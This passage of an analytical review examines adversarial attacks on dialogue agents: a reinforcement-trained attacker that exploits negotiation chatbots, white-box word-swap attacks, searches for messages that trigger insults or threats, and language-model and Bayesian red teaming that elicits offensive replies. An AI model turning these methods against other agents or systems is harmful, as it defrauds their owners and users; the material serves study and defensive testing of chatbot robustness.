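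The last test is how the attacker performs against other opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, write that they would hesitate to call a program an attack if it were simply a stronger player. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, but it lost to amateurs, so it must have been exploiting a weakness particular to KataGo.

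The same reasoning applies to the 2017 chatbots. The reinforcement-trained version outscored the supervised one, and people outscored both. That ranking is consistent, so the reinforcement-trained version may simply have been the better bargainer. Cheng and colleagues report no comparable test of their attacker against people.

### Does the difference matter to the owner?

Wang, Politi and colleagues count anything that reliably pushes the target towards worse results as a successful adversary, whether or not its messages look like an attack. Their attackers, trained only to maximise profit, relied mainly on urgency, invented procedures and plausible-sounding constraints, which a filter for suspicious text could easily miss. The owner of a negotiating agent loses the same money whether the agent misread a sentence or gave in to a stubborn partner.

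This is a good reason to count every loss when measuring an agent's vulnerability, but the owner also has to decide what to fix. If the agent misreads agreements, it can restate the terms and ask for confirmation before committing. This would probably have exposed the error in the "take book" dialogue without making the agent a tougher negotiator. If the agent breaks its price limit, the owner can take pricing away from the language model. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed set of rules calculates every price and the language model only puts the offers into words.

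Neither remedy makes an agent a good bargainer. *TERMS-Bench* included three rule-based negotiators that conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. They never broke a limit, but they won only 27% to 39% of the surplus, while 12 of the 13 language models won at least 52%. An agent that loses to hard bargaining needs a better strategy, which may include walking away more often and losing some deals.

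## How an attack is learned from conversations alone

At the start of its training, the 2019 attacker can write negotiation messages in English but has no plan for beating the target. It learns which wordings work from the results of playing thousands of complete negotiations.

### One round of training

Cheng and colleagues took over the procedure with which Lewis and colleagues had trained their chatbot to raise its own score, and changed the reward. One round runs as follows:

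1. The attacker and the target negotiate until one of them ends the conversation. The attacker draws each of its words at random from its own word probabilities.
2. The target enters its division and the attacker takes everything else. The program then calculates the reward r, which is the attacker's score minus the target's.
3. The program subtracts μ, the average reward over the dialogues so far.
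4. It gives each of the attacker's words a weight, which is r − μ multiplied by 0.95 for every place between that word and the end of the dialogue.
5. It changes the attacker's network so that words with a positive weight become more probable in the same situation and words with a negative weight less so. The target's network stays as it was.

In symbols, the weight of the word xₜ is

R(xₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ),

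where t is the word's position, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is the discount of 0.95. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, which scales every change to the network, and clipped gradients above 1.0, which caps the size of a change. The four epochs of training probably took about 9,000 dialogues.

Lewis and colleagues print the formula above with a sum over all the learner's words in front of the right-hand side, and Cheng and colleagues print the same version with only the reward replaced. Taken literally, this version gives every word the total weight of all the learner's words. If the attacker wrote only the last ten words of a dialogue and r − μ was 5, each of them would get a weight of about 40, instead of weights rising from 3.2 to 5.

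The summation sign is almost certainly a mistake. Both papers explain that the discount rewards actions near the end more strongly, but the sum would give every word the same weight. Lewis and colleagues' next formula, for the update, already sums over the words, so the earlier sum isn't needed.

### Why the target's weights are unnecessary

Training the attacker requires calculating how a small change in its network would affect its average lead. A short derivation shows that this can be done without the target's network, even though the lead depends heavily on how the target reacts.

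Let φ stand for the attacker's weights and θ for the target's. A complete dialogue d has the probability P(d), which is the product of the probabilities of all its words. The attacker's average lead is

J(φ) = Σ P(d) r(d),

summed over every possible dialogue. The gradient ∇J is the list of slopes of J, one for each of the attacker's weights, and moving the weights along it raises J fastest. Because ∇P = P ∇log P,

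∇J = Σ P(d) r(d) ∇log P(d).

This is an average over dialogues, so the program can estimate it by playing some dialogues and averaging r(d) ∇log P(d). It never has to list all the possible ones. The logarithm also turns the product of word probabilities into a sum with two parts:

log P(d) = Σ log p(attacker's words; φ) + Σ log p(target's words; θ).

The part for the target's words doesn't contain φ. The attacker's weights influence which messages the target receives, but once those messages are fixed, the target's word probabilities are the same whatever φ is. Their slope with respect to φ is therefore zero, and only the attacker's own words remain:

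∇J = average of r(d) Σ ∇log p(attacker's words; φ).

The target's choice of division affects this expression only through the number r(d). OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on these methods, and Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, give the general argument that the learner's environment doesn't depend on the learner's weights, so its slopes with respect to those weights are zero. In the 2019 attack, the target is part of the environment. The target could equally be a set of hand-written rules or a person, as long as someone can score the outcome.

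Subtracting μ leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The probabilities of all dialogues add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so ∇log P averages to zero, and multiplying it by a constant such as μ doesn't change that. Lewis and colleagues gave two reasons for the subtraction. Their rewards were never negative, so without subtracting μ, even a poor deal would have made the learner's words more probable. The subtraction can also make the estimate less noisy. A lead can be negative, so the first reason mostly doesn't apply to the 2019 attack, but the second still does.

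The discount does change the direction, because it gives more weight to late words, whereas the derivation weights all the attacker's words equally. This is reasonable if the last few messages decide what the target enters, but less helpful if the attacker's most effective move would be its opening demand. Lewis and colleagues' human dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or about 50 words. In a dialogue of that length, the first word gets only 8% of the last word's weight.

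### One update in numbers

The attacker won the dialogue over one book, four hats and one ball 9–2, so the reward r is 7. If this dialogue had come up during training when the running average μ was 2, r − μ would be 5, and the last word would get a weight of 5. A word ten places earlier would get 5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 3.0, but in this dialogue the target wrote that word, so it is left out of the update. The table shows some of the attacker's words, counting the marker at the end of each turn as a word.

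| Attacker's word | Places before the end | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that ends the conversation | 0 | 5.0 |
| "rest", in "take book you get rest" | 4 | 4.1 |
| "take", in the same message | 8 | 3.3 |
| "2", in "i want the hats and 2 balls" | 19 | 1.9 |
| "i", the first word of the dialogue | 24 | 1.5 |

How far such a weight moves a probability depends on the network. In a toy example, an attacker chooses among three words with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Each word has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If the attacker picks the 20% word, the update raises that word's score by 0.1 × weight × 0.8 and lowers the other two scores by 0.1 × weight × 0.5 and 0.1 × weight × 0.3. The word's probability rises to 32% with a weight of 5 and to 27% with a weight of 3. With a weight of −3, after a disappointing dialogue, it falls to 15%.

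Clipping makes these steps much smaller. Cheng and colleagues don't define their limit further, but in supervised training Lewis and colleagues applied theirs to the gradient's overall length. If Cheng and colleagues' limit works the same way, the program shrinks any gradient longer than 1.0 to a length of 1.0. The toy gradient for a weight of 5 has a length of 4.95, so after clipping the word's probability would rise only to 22%.

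When the limit applies, a lead of 9 points changes the network no more than a lead of 7 would have after the same conversation. The program shrinks the whole gradient by one factor, so the relative differences between early and late words remain. Neither paper reports how often the limit applied. If it applied often, the attacker learned mainly from whether a dialogue had gone better or worse than usual, and much less from by how much.

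### The price of learning from a final score

Each negotiation produces a single number, and the program has to spread it over every word the attacker wrote. In the example above, the attacker asked for two balls although the pile held only one. The request probably didn't help, yet the word "2" gets a weight of 1.9, so the update makes the same mistake more likely. Such mistakes cancel out only if they appear about as often in bad dialogues as in good ones, which takes many dialogues.

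A rough calculation shows why an attacker trained by reinforcement learning would learn very little from a few dozen conversations. Suppose the attacker's lead varies from dialogue to dialogue with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one phrase increases that lead by half a point more than another. A tester would need about 800 dialogues with each phrase before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If the difference were a whole point, 200 would be enough. These figures aren't requirements, because reinforcement learning doesn't compare phrases one pair at a time, and the attacker's network can apply what it learns about one sentence to similar ones.

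Part of the variation comes from the item values rather than from what either side writes. These values differ between scenarios, and some scenarios allow a much larger lead than others. Because μ is one average over all scenarios, an ordinary performance counts as a success in a favourable scenario, while a good one may count as a failure in an unfavourable scenario.

The reward also doesn't measure whether messages are grammatical English. If an ungrammatical message leads to good deals, the program makes it more probable, so the attacker's language can drift away from what a person would write. The 2019 attacker was probably updated regularly on human dialogues, as the 2017 chatbot was to limit drift, although Cheng and colleagues don't mention this. The message "Take book you get rest" suggests that some drift occurred anyway.

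An attacker whose language drifts away from human usage may find faults that ordinary partners never would, because a target trained on human sentences is more likely to misread odd ones. However, those faults may matter less in practice if only odd messages trigger them, and a developer could block some of these messages with a check for unnatural language.

### Changing the reward changes the attack

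The reward determines which deals the training procedure reinforces, so the same program could train a better negotiator in 2017 and an attacker in 2019. The table compares three divisions of the earlier pile of three books, three hats and one ball under the 2017 reward, the 2019 reward and a purely destructive one. The attacker has the values the human had in the earlier example, and the target has the chatbot's.

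| Attacker receives | Attacker's score (2017 reward) | Attacker's score minus target's (2019 reward) | Minus the target's score (destructive reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 books | 6 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 hats, 1 ball | 4 | +1 | −3 |
| 3 books, 1 hat | 7 | +2 | −5 |

The 2017 reward is higher for the three books than for the hats and the ball, and the 2019 reward is lower. If the running average lay between the two results under each reward, the same conversations would shift the attacker's word choices in opposite directions.

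The destructive reward is closest to Cheng and colleagues' own definition of robustness, which refers only to the target's score. It ranks the hats and the ball above the three books and a hat, because the target gets 3 points instead of 5. The 2019 reward reverses this ranking. The learned attack is therefore an indirect search for the worst case, and an attacker trained only to lower the target's score might have found a lower score. Such an attacker would be less like a real opponent, who normally wants something for itself.

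### Making a chatbot give a chosen reply

A reward can also specify a reply the attacker wants. Around the same time, researchers used this idea against open-ended chatbots, which have no task or score. These experiments were simpler than a negotiation because the attacker sent one message and the chatbot answered once.

#### A search that used the chatbot's gradients

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, asked whether any message could make a well-behaved chatbot produce an insult or a threat. They trained chatbots on three collections of conversations: technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, Switchboard telephone calls, and film subtitles. They then wrote 1,000 malicious replies and searched for messages that would trigger them.

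Their search is a white-box attack that starts from an arbitrary message and improves it one word at a time. At each position, the program uses the chatbot's gradients to pick the 100 replacement words most likely to make the malicious reply more probable, tries them all, and keeps the best. It goes through the message up to 50 times and repeats the whole search from ten starting points. Each reply on the list needs a new search because nothing learned from one carries over to the next.

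The results depended on how the chatbot chose its words. When it always took the most probable next word, the search triggered none of the malicious replies from the Ubuntu and Switchboard chatbots. It triggered 3% to 6.6% of them from the chatbots trained on subtitles, which contain many insults. The search also found triggers for 65% to 82.8% of the ordinary replies that the Ubuntu chatbots were known to give, which shows that the search itself worked.

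For chatbots that draw their words at random, He and Glass counted a success when the malicious reply was at least as probable, per word, as the real replies in their test data. Even when they required the triggering message to look like normal writing, they succeeded for about 49% of the malicious replies on their list on Ubuntu, 19% on Switchboard and 60% on the subtitles. They suggest that training had taught the chatbots what to say without teaching them what to avoid. For example, "kill" appeared constantly in the Ubuntu training data because users were discussing how to kill a process.

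These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a reply can meet the threshold and still be very improbable. For one of the Ubuntu chatbots, the threshold corresponds to about 1.9% per word, so a four-word threat that barely met it would, with its end marker, have a probability of about one in 400 million. But any particular sentence is improbable in open conversation, even a good reply. When He and Glass used a stricter criterion that required every word to pass the threshold, success fell to about 10% on Ubuntu and the subtitles and to zero on Switchboard. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) later trained chatbots against such triggers until the search could no longer elicit many of the replies it had previously obtained.

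#### Learning to write the message

In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked a public chatbot without access to its gradients, using only its replies. The chatbot had been trained on 2.5 million exchanges from Twitter. They trained a second network, the Reverse Dialogue Generator, which takes a desired reply and writes a message intended to produce it. Once trained, it can be used to try to elicit any number of replies.

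The researchers first sent the chatbot 160,000 tweets, recorded its answers, and trained the generator to recover each tweet from the answer. They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the similarity between the chatbot's reply and the desired one. To measure similarity, they averaged the numerical representations of the words in each sentence and compared the averages. An identical reply scored 1, and they counted any score below 0.5 as 0.

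They tested the generator on replies the chatbot had given to other messages and on real tweets, with 200 of each in three length groups. They counted a similarity of 0.5 as success. When the generator could try many messages, it succeeded in roughly 80% to 100% of cases. It did much better on the chatbot's own replies than on the real tweets. They attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to give the same bland answers to everything.

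In *Chat as Expected*, Liu, Derr and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each desired reply, an approach that the 2019 paper had dismissed as needing too many interactions. To judge each word's contribution, the program completes the unfinished message five times after each word, sends the results to the chatbot and averages the rewards to estimate how promising the message was at that point. In a negotiation, this would mean returning to the same moment and playing out the rest of the dialogue several times, which is easy in a simulation but impossible with a live counterpart.

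The next table gives the average similarity for the real tweets. Both papers report the same figures for the messages that people originally answered with these tweets, so they evidently tested the same chatbot on the same sentences.

| Message sent to the chatbot | 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human message | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| 2019 generator before reinforcement learning | 0.446 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
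| 2019 generator after it, one message | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
| 2019 generator after it, best of 50 messages | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| 2019 generator after it, best of 200 messages | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 2020 attacker | 0.690 | 0.726 | 0.748 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score of the generator's first attempt by only 0.03 to 0.04. Sending 50 messages and keeping the best added another 0.11 to 0.12, so most of the improvement came from trial and error during the attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues don't report a best-of-50 result for the generator before reinforcement learning, which would show how much the learning helped. The 2020 attacker began each search with the five messages, out of 200,000 already tried, whose replies came closest to the desired one. Its paper likewise doesn't report how close those replies were before any learning.

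The success threshold is also lenient, because the original human messages already averaged above 0.5 for tweets of four words or more. The measure ignores word order and can miss differences in meaning. For example, "i'm sure she'll be fine" and "i'm sure she'll be a good one" scored 0.946.

Liu, Derr and colleagues' other task, making the chatbot use a chosen word, has a clearer criterion for success, although its reward relied on the chatbot's internal probabilities. They succeeded with 65% of 200 common words and 30% of 50 malicious or obscene ones. The common words took 12.64 rounds on average. The malicious ones took 38.73, and each of those rounds used twice as many sentences. At the published settings, those averages amount to up to about 1,600 trial sentences for a common word and 9,700 for a malicious one, which is about as many queries as the 2019 negotiation attacker used in all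 its training.

The headline figures do not show that the black-box attacks outperformed the white-box search, because the goals were different. In the white-box search, He and Glass wanted the exact words of a threat or an insult. The black-box attack accepted a reply with a similar meaning, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a survey that shares two authors with *Say What I Want*. Most of the 2019 and 2020 successes were approximations of ordinary tweets. Xu, Ma and colleagues also write that the white-box method hardly ever succeeded with malicious replies, but that is true only when the chatbot always takes the most probable word.

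## The 2019 experiment and other comparisons of learned with unlearned attacks

Unlike the researchers who attacked open-ended chatbots, Cheng and colleagues gave all their attackers the same goal, to finish a negotiation with more points than the target, and ran them against the same two chatbots. The attacks can therefore be compared directly, although the comparison has several gaps.

### Results against the two targets

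Cheng and colleagues tested each attack on 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. For comparison with ordinary play, they had the reinforcement-trained chatbot take the attacker's place under the original rules. The actual attackers all played under the complement rule, so they always closed a deal. The table lists the attacker's average score before the target's.

| Attacker | Access | Scores, supervised target | Advantage | Scores, reinforcement-trained target | Advantage |
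|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | Conversation | 7.23 to 4.55 | 2.68 | 5.05 to 5.00 | 0.05 |
| Sentence transfer | Black-box | 6.41 to 6.54 | −0.13 | 5.65 to 6.84 | −1.19 |
| Learned attack | Black-box | 8.28 to 4.03 | 4.25 | 7.11 to 4.79 | 2.32 |
| Preemptive attack | White-box | 7.76 to 4.95 | 2.81 | 6.78 to 6.01 | 0.77 |
| Reactive attack | White-box | 8.83 to 3.43 | 5.40 | 8.72 to 3.77 | 4.95 |
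| Best white-box combination | White-box | 8.79 to 2.96 | 5.83 | 8.73 to 2.95 | 5.78 |

The learned attack beat ordinary play by 1.57 points against the supervised target and by 2.27 against the reinforcement-trained target. The best white-box combination, which had full access to the target, beat ordinary play by 3.15 and 5.73 points. The learned attack therefore achieved about 50% and 40% of the white-box gain.

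The white-box attacks send ordinary messages at first, then use the target's weights to find wording changes that should lower the target's score. In the reactive attack, the altered message should make the target end the conversation at once and enter a poor division. In the preemptive attack, the message should make the target lower its demand in its next reply, after which the attacker ends the conversation. The best combination tries both attacks at every turn and sends an ordinary message when neither seems likely to work.

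These were the best results in the experiment, but a more thorough search might do better. The reactive search replaces only two words of a message, to keep it readable. Timing made little difference. When Cheng and colleagues launched the reactive attack after one, two, three or four turns, its advantage over the reinforcement-trained target varied between 4.84 and 5.52 without a clear trend.

The learned attack outperformed the preemptive attack on both targets, so reading the target's weights doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Against the reinforcement-trained target, the two won almost equally often (69.35% and 69.23% of dialogues), but the learned attack's average advantage was three times as large. The preemptive attack is difficult because the target writes another message before the conversation ends, and the attacker has to influence both that message and the final entry. The learned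 attacker had also practised on dialogues, probably thousands of them, and could shape the conversation from its opening message.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-trained target is more robust than the supervised one. The learned attack scored 4.25 against the supervised target and only 2.32 against the reinforcement-trained one. The best white-box combination did almost equally well against both, scoring 5.83 and 5.78 and leaving the targets with 2.96 and 2.95 points. A second combination, which sends a reused sentence when neither white-box attack is expected to work, did slightly better against the reinforcement-trained target (5.70) than against the supervised one (5.62). Reinforcement training seems to have made the chatbot harder to exploit without removing the weaknesses that a well-informed attacker could find. A developer who ran only the black-box attacks would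 have overestimated how much safer the reinforcement-trained version was.

### Why reused sentences did badly

For the sentence-transfer attack, Cheng and colleagues collected the last sentences an attacker had written in dialogues that went well for it. In a new dialogue, the attacker negotiated normally for three turns and then sent one of these sentences. If the conversation ended before that, the attacker never used a stored sentence. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

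They attribute the poor results to differences in item values and conversation histories. A closing demand for the hats may be worth 8 points to the attacker in one scenario and nothing in another. An offer to give up the book is a concession only if the target wants the book. Unlike stored sentences, the learned attacker's messages can change with the item values and conversation history.

Sentence transfer might have avoided part of the problem by choosing sentences from dialogues with similar values. Cheng and colleagues picked the stored sentence at random when they added sentence transfer to their white-box combination, and they describe no matching step for the standalone attack either. By their account, the inserted sentence came from the reinforcement-trained attacker, so the two methods were not independent, and the comparison mainly shows that the attacker's closing lines work poorly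 outside the dialogues for which it generated them.

Whether the stored sentences did harm depends on which version of the chatbot wrote the opening messages. Cheng and colleagues call it the "regular speaking module", which could mean either one. If it was the reinforcement-trained version, the attack reduced an advantage of 2.68 to −0.13 and one of 0.05 to −1.19.

If the attacker was the supervised chatbot, its score difference of −0.13 against another supervised chatbot would mean that the stored sentences changed little, because Lewis and colleagues found that two supervised chatbots score about the same against each other. Against the reinforcement-trained chatbot, the supervised one normally trails by 2.68 points. The complement rule could have reduced that deficit to 1.64 at best, because only 10.43% of those dialogues ended without agreement and no lead can exceed 10 points. A deficit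 of 1.19 would therefore mean that the stored sentences helped. Sentence transfer was a weak attack under either reading, but it made the attacker worse only under the first.

### How much was due to the attack training?

Any chatbot trained to bargain for points could gain much of the learned attack's advantage over the supervised target. The attacker probably began as a copy of the supervised chatbot, in which case its advantage rose from about −0.1 to 4.25. Ordinary reinforcement training had already raised the same chatbot's advantage to 2.68, nearly two-thirds of the way to 4.25.

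The look-ahead chatbot is an even stronger ordinary player. In the tests by Lewis and colleagues, its advantage over the supervised chatbot was 4.1, close to the learned attack's 4.25. It achieved this without the complement rule and despite losing 5.6% of its deals, and nobody had rewarded it for the target's losses. The tests used only 252 scenarios, so the difference between 4.1 and 4.25 could easily be due to chance.

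Looking ahead has its own advantage, because the network that simulates the rest of the conversation is similar to the target's and so probably predicts the target's replies well. Still, a good bargainer with a good model of its opponent did about as well as the learned attack, which weakens the case that the learned attack found something special about the supervised target.

The result against the reinforcement-trained target is better evidence of an attack. The ordinary player there was apparently a copy of the target, so one would expect an advantage near 0, and the learned attack raised it to 2.32. Neither paper reports how the look-ahead chatbot does against this target, which would show whether the attack training achieved more than better planning could.

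#### The target's own score

The reinforcement-trained target's average score fell only slightly under the learned attack, from 5.00 points in ordinary play to 4.79, but this comparison seems to understate the harm. The ordinary average includes the 23.64% of negotiations that failed and earned the target nothing, while none of the attack dialogues failed.

Dividing the ordinary scores by the agreement rate gives the averages for completed deals. The target averaged 6.55 points per completed deal in ordinary play, and the attack lowered that average by 1.76. The attacker's average rose by only 0.50, from 6.61 to 7.11. The two sides' combined points per deal fell from 13.2 to 11.9, which suggests that the attacker gained part of its advantage by steering the target into wasteful deals, as the attacker's reward encouraged.

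#### Could the complement rule explain the difference?

Cheng and colleagues didn't test an ordinary player with the complement rule, but their figures put limits on what the rule could have done for one. Adding it changes nothing in dialogues where the entries already match. It matters only in the dialogues that would otherwise have failed, where the advantage would have been 0. If f is the share of such dialogues and a is the ordinary player's average lead in them under the rule, then

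new advantage = old advantage + f × a.

Against the supervised target, f is 0.1043. To match the learned attack's 4.25, the ordinary player would need an impossible average lead of 15 points in those dialogues. Against the reinforcement-trained target, f is 0.2364 and the necessary lead is 9.6 points. That is theoretically possible, but the ordinary player would have to take almost everything of value in nearly every dialogue that had failed.

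The rule therefore can't account for the learned attack's whole lead over ordinary play, but it makes the 50% and 40% figures less certain. If the ordinary player's average lead in the rescued dialogues was between −3 and 3 points, the learned attack would have achieved 44% to 54% of the best white-box gain against the supervised target, and 31% to 46% against the reinforcement-trained target.

This calculation applies the rule to an ordinary player only after the game is over. The learned attacker trained with the rule in place, so it could learn to write ambiguous messages that would have led to conflicting entries, and no points, under the original rules. An ordinary player trained with the rule might have learned to do the same. Measuring that effect would require training both kinds of player with and without the rule.

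#### Chance and practice

The results have no error bars, but a rough limit on the sampling error is easy to calculate. A lead always lies between −10 and 10 points, so its standard deviation can't exceed 10, and the standard error of an average over 2,000 dialogues can't exceed about 0.22. The learned attack's leads over ordinary play are much too large to be due to chance in testing. But Cheng and colleagues also rank their white-box combination that waits for a better moment above the one that sends stored sentences, and chance could account for those differences, which are only 0.21 and 0.08 points.

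The limit doesn't account for variation in training. An attacker trained again from the same starting point would see different conversations and might end up better or worse. Cheng and colleagues report one result for each target and don't indicate how much it would vary between training runs.

In ordinary play between two copies of the reinforcement-trained chatbot, the copy in the attacker's seat reportedly scored higher in 44.70% of dialogues (its positive advantage rate). Since 76.36% ended in agreement, the other copy can have scored higher in at most 31.66%, which is odd for identical players with almost equal average scores. The numbers make sense if 44.70% is a share of the agreed dialogues only, which would be about 34% of all dialogues. The rise to the learned attack's 69.35% would then be larger than it looks.

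Finally, the attackers didn't have equal amounts of practice. The learned attacker probably trained on about twice as many conversations as the ordinary player of Lewis and colleagues. The white-box attacks needed no practice dialogues, but for every message they test many possible word changes on the target's network. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many dialogues they searched for good closing lines to use in sentence transfer. A fair comparison of black-box methods would give each the same number of conversations with the target and plot its advantage as that number grows, since a method that works well after 9,000 dialogues may be useless after 100.

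### The figure in the abstract

In the abstract, Cheng and colleagues write that their attacks reduced the reinforcement-trained chatbot's average advantage from 2.68 to −5.76. The −5.76, the study's best-known number, evidently comes from the best white-box combination rather than the learned attack. The results table gives that combination's result as 5.78 from the attacker's side.

The two figures also involve different opponents. The chatbot's lead of 2.68 was over the supervised version, a weak bargainer. Against an equal opponent, the chatbot's advantage was close to 0 before any attack.

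| Comparison for the reinforcement-trained target | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract: supervised opponent, then best white-box attack | 2.68 | −5.76 | 8.44 |
| Equal opponent, then best white-box attack | −0.05 | −5.78 | 5.73 |
| Equal opponent, then learned attack | −0.05 | −2.32 | 2.27 |

The supervised opponent is a reasonable baseline, because the attackers may have been built from that version. With this baseline, the learned attack would have lowered the target's advantage by 5.00 points. But for a company worried about outsiders who can only talk to its agent, the relevant figure is −2.32, whichever baseline it prefers.

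### Test questions written by language models

Researchers later compared learned and unlearned attacks on chatbots in general conversation. They call such attacks red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. They usually measure success by the share of messages that draw a reply labeled offensive by a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot that DeepMind had built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They used another copy of Gopher to write opening questions and compared four ways of getting it to do so:

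- **Prompting:** The model continues a list of questions to ask someone, with no information about the target.
- **Few-shot prompting:** The list already contains five earlier questions, chosen so that those with offensive replies appear more often.
- **Supervised learning:** Further training makes the model more likely to write questions like those that succeeded.
- **Reinforcement learning:** Starting from the supervised version, the model receives a higher reward the more confident the classifier is that the reply is offensive.

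Without a constraint, reinforcement learning might produce the same successful question repeatedly. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the model's original word probabilities, and tried three strengths of it. Their measures of variety included how much the questions overlapped in wording and the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Overlap | Unique three-word sequences |
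|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Few-shot prompting of a smaller model, most selective setting | 13.4% | 33.7 | 79.1% |
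| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Reinforcement learning was by far the most successful method, but mostly because it produced similar questions over and over. With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word. A developer learns of only one fault from hundreds of offensive replies to variations on one question, but that question is enough for an attacker who only needs the chatbot to fail once.

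With the strong penalty, reinforcement learning did little better than the smaller model, which had 7 billion weights and no training on the target's replies. The smaller model's questions were more varied, but 36.1% of them were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for reinforcement learning. A filter on incoming messages would therefore have stopped more of the smaller model's questions.

The methods also differ in how many messages they need. Perez and colleagues sent the chatbot 500,000 questions generated by prompting, which drew 18,444 offensive replies. Their few-shot prompting, supervised learning and reinforcement learning all build on these results, so the reinforcement-trained model depended on half a million exchanges before its own training began. Once trained, it could draw as many offensive replies with about 44,000 questions. That is efficient for a developer who can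 run the target freely, but Perez and colleagues point out that an outsider would face a limit on the number of messages. They also used the target model to write the attacks, which they note outsiders can't easily do. The 2019 negotiation attacker may in effect have done the same.

These questions were single messages, so the experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning can plan a conversation. Perez and colleagues also generated whole dialogues of up to 16 turns, but only with prompted models. Offensive replies became more frequent as the adversarial dialogues went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. A test that stops after one exchange would miss these effects, and a test of only the opening demands would miss much of a negotiation.

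*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) also found that attacking models tended to move, over several rounds, from topics with a low success rate to topics where they succeeded more easily. Such an attacker can therefore have a high overall success rate even though it has hardly tested the topics on which the target is most robust.

### Getting more from each query

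Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, tried to find as many different failures as possible with a fixed number of messages. Their method uses all the replies so far to choose each new message, but it doesn't train a language model to write attacks.

The search begins with a large pool of ready-made messages. Let f(u) be the offensiveness of the target's reply to message u, on a scale from −1 to 1, where anything above 0 counts as offensive. The program sends 50 random messages and fits a statistical model to the results. For every untested message, this model gives a predicted score and a measure of its uncertainty. In its basic form, the method then picks the message with the highest expected improvement,

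EI(u) = E[max(f(u) − f⁺, 0)],

where f⁺ is the score to beat and E stands for the average over the model's uncertainty.

The program can prefer a message with a lower predicted score if that prediction is more uncertain. With f⁺ at 0, a message with a predicted score of −0.2 and no uncertainty has an expected improvement of 0. A message with a predicted score of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has an expected improvement of about 0.05, so the program tries it instead. Lee and colleagues also subtract a penalty for overlap with earlier successes, which keeps the search from collecting near-copies. A more powerful version may replace up to three words in a message before sending it.

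The table shows their results against BlenderBot, an open-domain chatbot with 3 billion weights. One pool holds about a million questions written by a language model, and the other holds about 116,000 messages from ConvAI2, a collection of recorded dialogues. The overlap scores aren't comparable with those of Perez and colleagues, who calculated theirs differently.

| Method | Queries, generated pool | Success | Overlap | Queries, ConvAI2 pool | Success | Overlap |
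|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20,000 | 0.8% | 51.6 | 20,000 | 1.1% | 34.6 |
| Few-shot prompting | About 1,020,000 | 7.4% | 49.6 | About 136,000 | 13.1% | 42.7 |
| Supervised learning | About 1,020,000 | 12.0% | 58.9 | About 136,000 | 16.4% | 46.6 |
| Bayesian search, choice only | 20,000 | 10.3% | 50.8 | 20,000 | 4.3% | 33.7 |
| Bayesian search with edits | 20,000 | 39.1% | 48.6 | 20,000 | 44.0% | 33.8 |

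All success rates are for the final 20,000 messages. Few-shot prompting and supervised learning needed the target's replies to the entire pool beforehand, which gave them far more information. The Bayesian search with edits still succeeded about three times as often as either, and its messages were more varied.

Without edits, the search did poorly on ConvAI2 because the pool contained so few successful messages. If 1.1% of the 116,000 messages draw an offensive reply, the pool holds only about 1,300 successes, so 20,000 queries could succeed at most about 6% of the time. The search's success rate of 4.3% means it found about two-thirds of them. Edits help because they let the program try messages that aren't in the pool.

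Lee and colleagues didn't include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that Bayesian search is better than a learned attack. But the methods used for comparison in such studies are often easy to improve, as their results show. They allowed 5,000 queries in a test on Marv, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Sending the most offensive messages in the pool, without learning anything from Marv's replies, succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for supervised learning and 82.8% for the Bayesian search with edits. Only a Bayesian search that also used the offensiveness of the messages did better, at 88.1%.

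The method would need changes to work in a negotiation. A ready-made message suits only some item values and some conversations, which is why sentence transfer failed. The search would have to be over strategies, such as how much to demand at first and how fast to concede, and each trial would take a whole negotiation. It might still need fewer dialogues than reinforcement learning, because a few such choices allow far fewer possibilities than all sequences of words.

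### When the classifier is wrong

Fixed rules determine a negotiation attacker's points, but an attacker rewarded by a classifier can also succeed by finding messages that the classifier misjudges. To check for this, Lee and colleagues showed people 500 exchanges from the ConvAI2 test for each of three methods. An exchange counted as offensive if at least two of three people thought so.

| Method | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by people | Flagged by both |
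|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 55 | 48 | 21 |
| Supervised learning | 89 | 48 | 25 |
| Bayesian search with edits | 224 | 186 | 131 |

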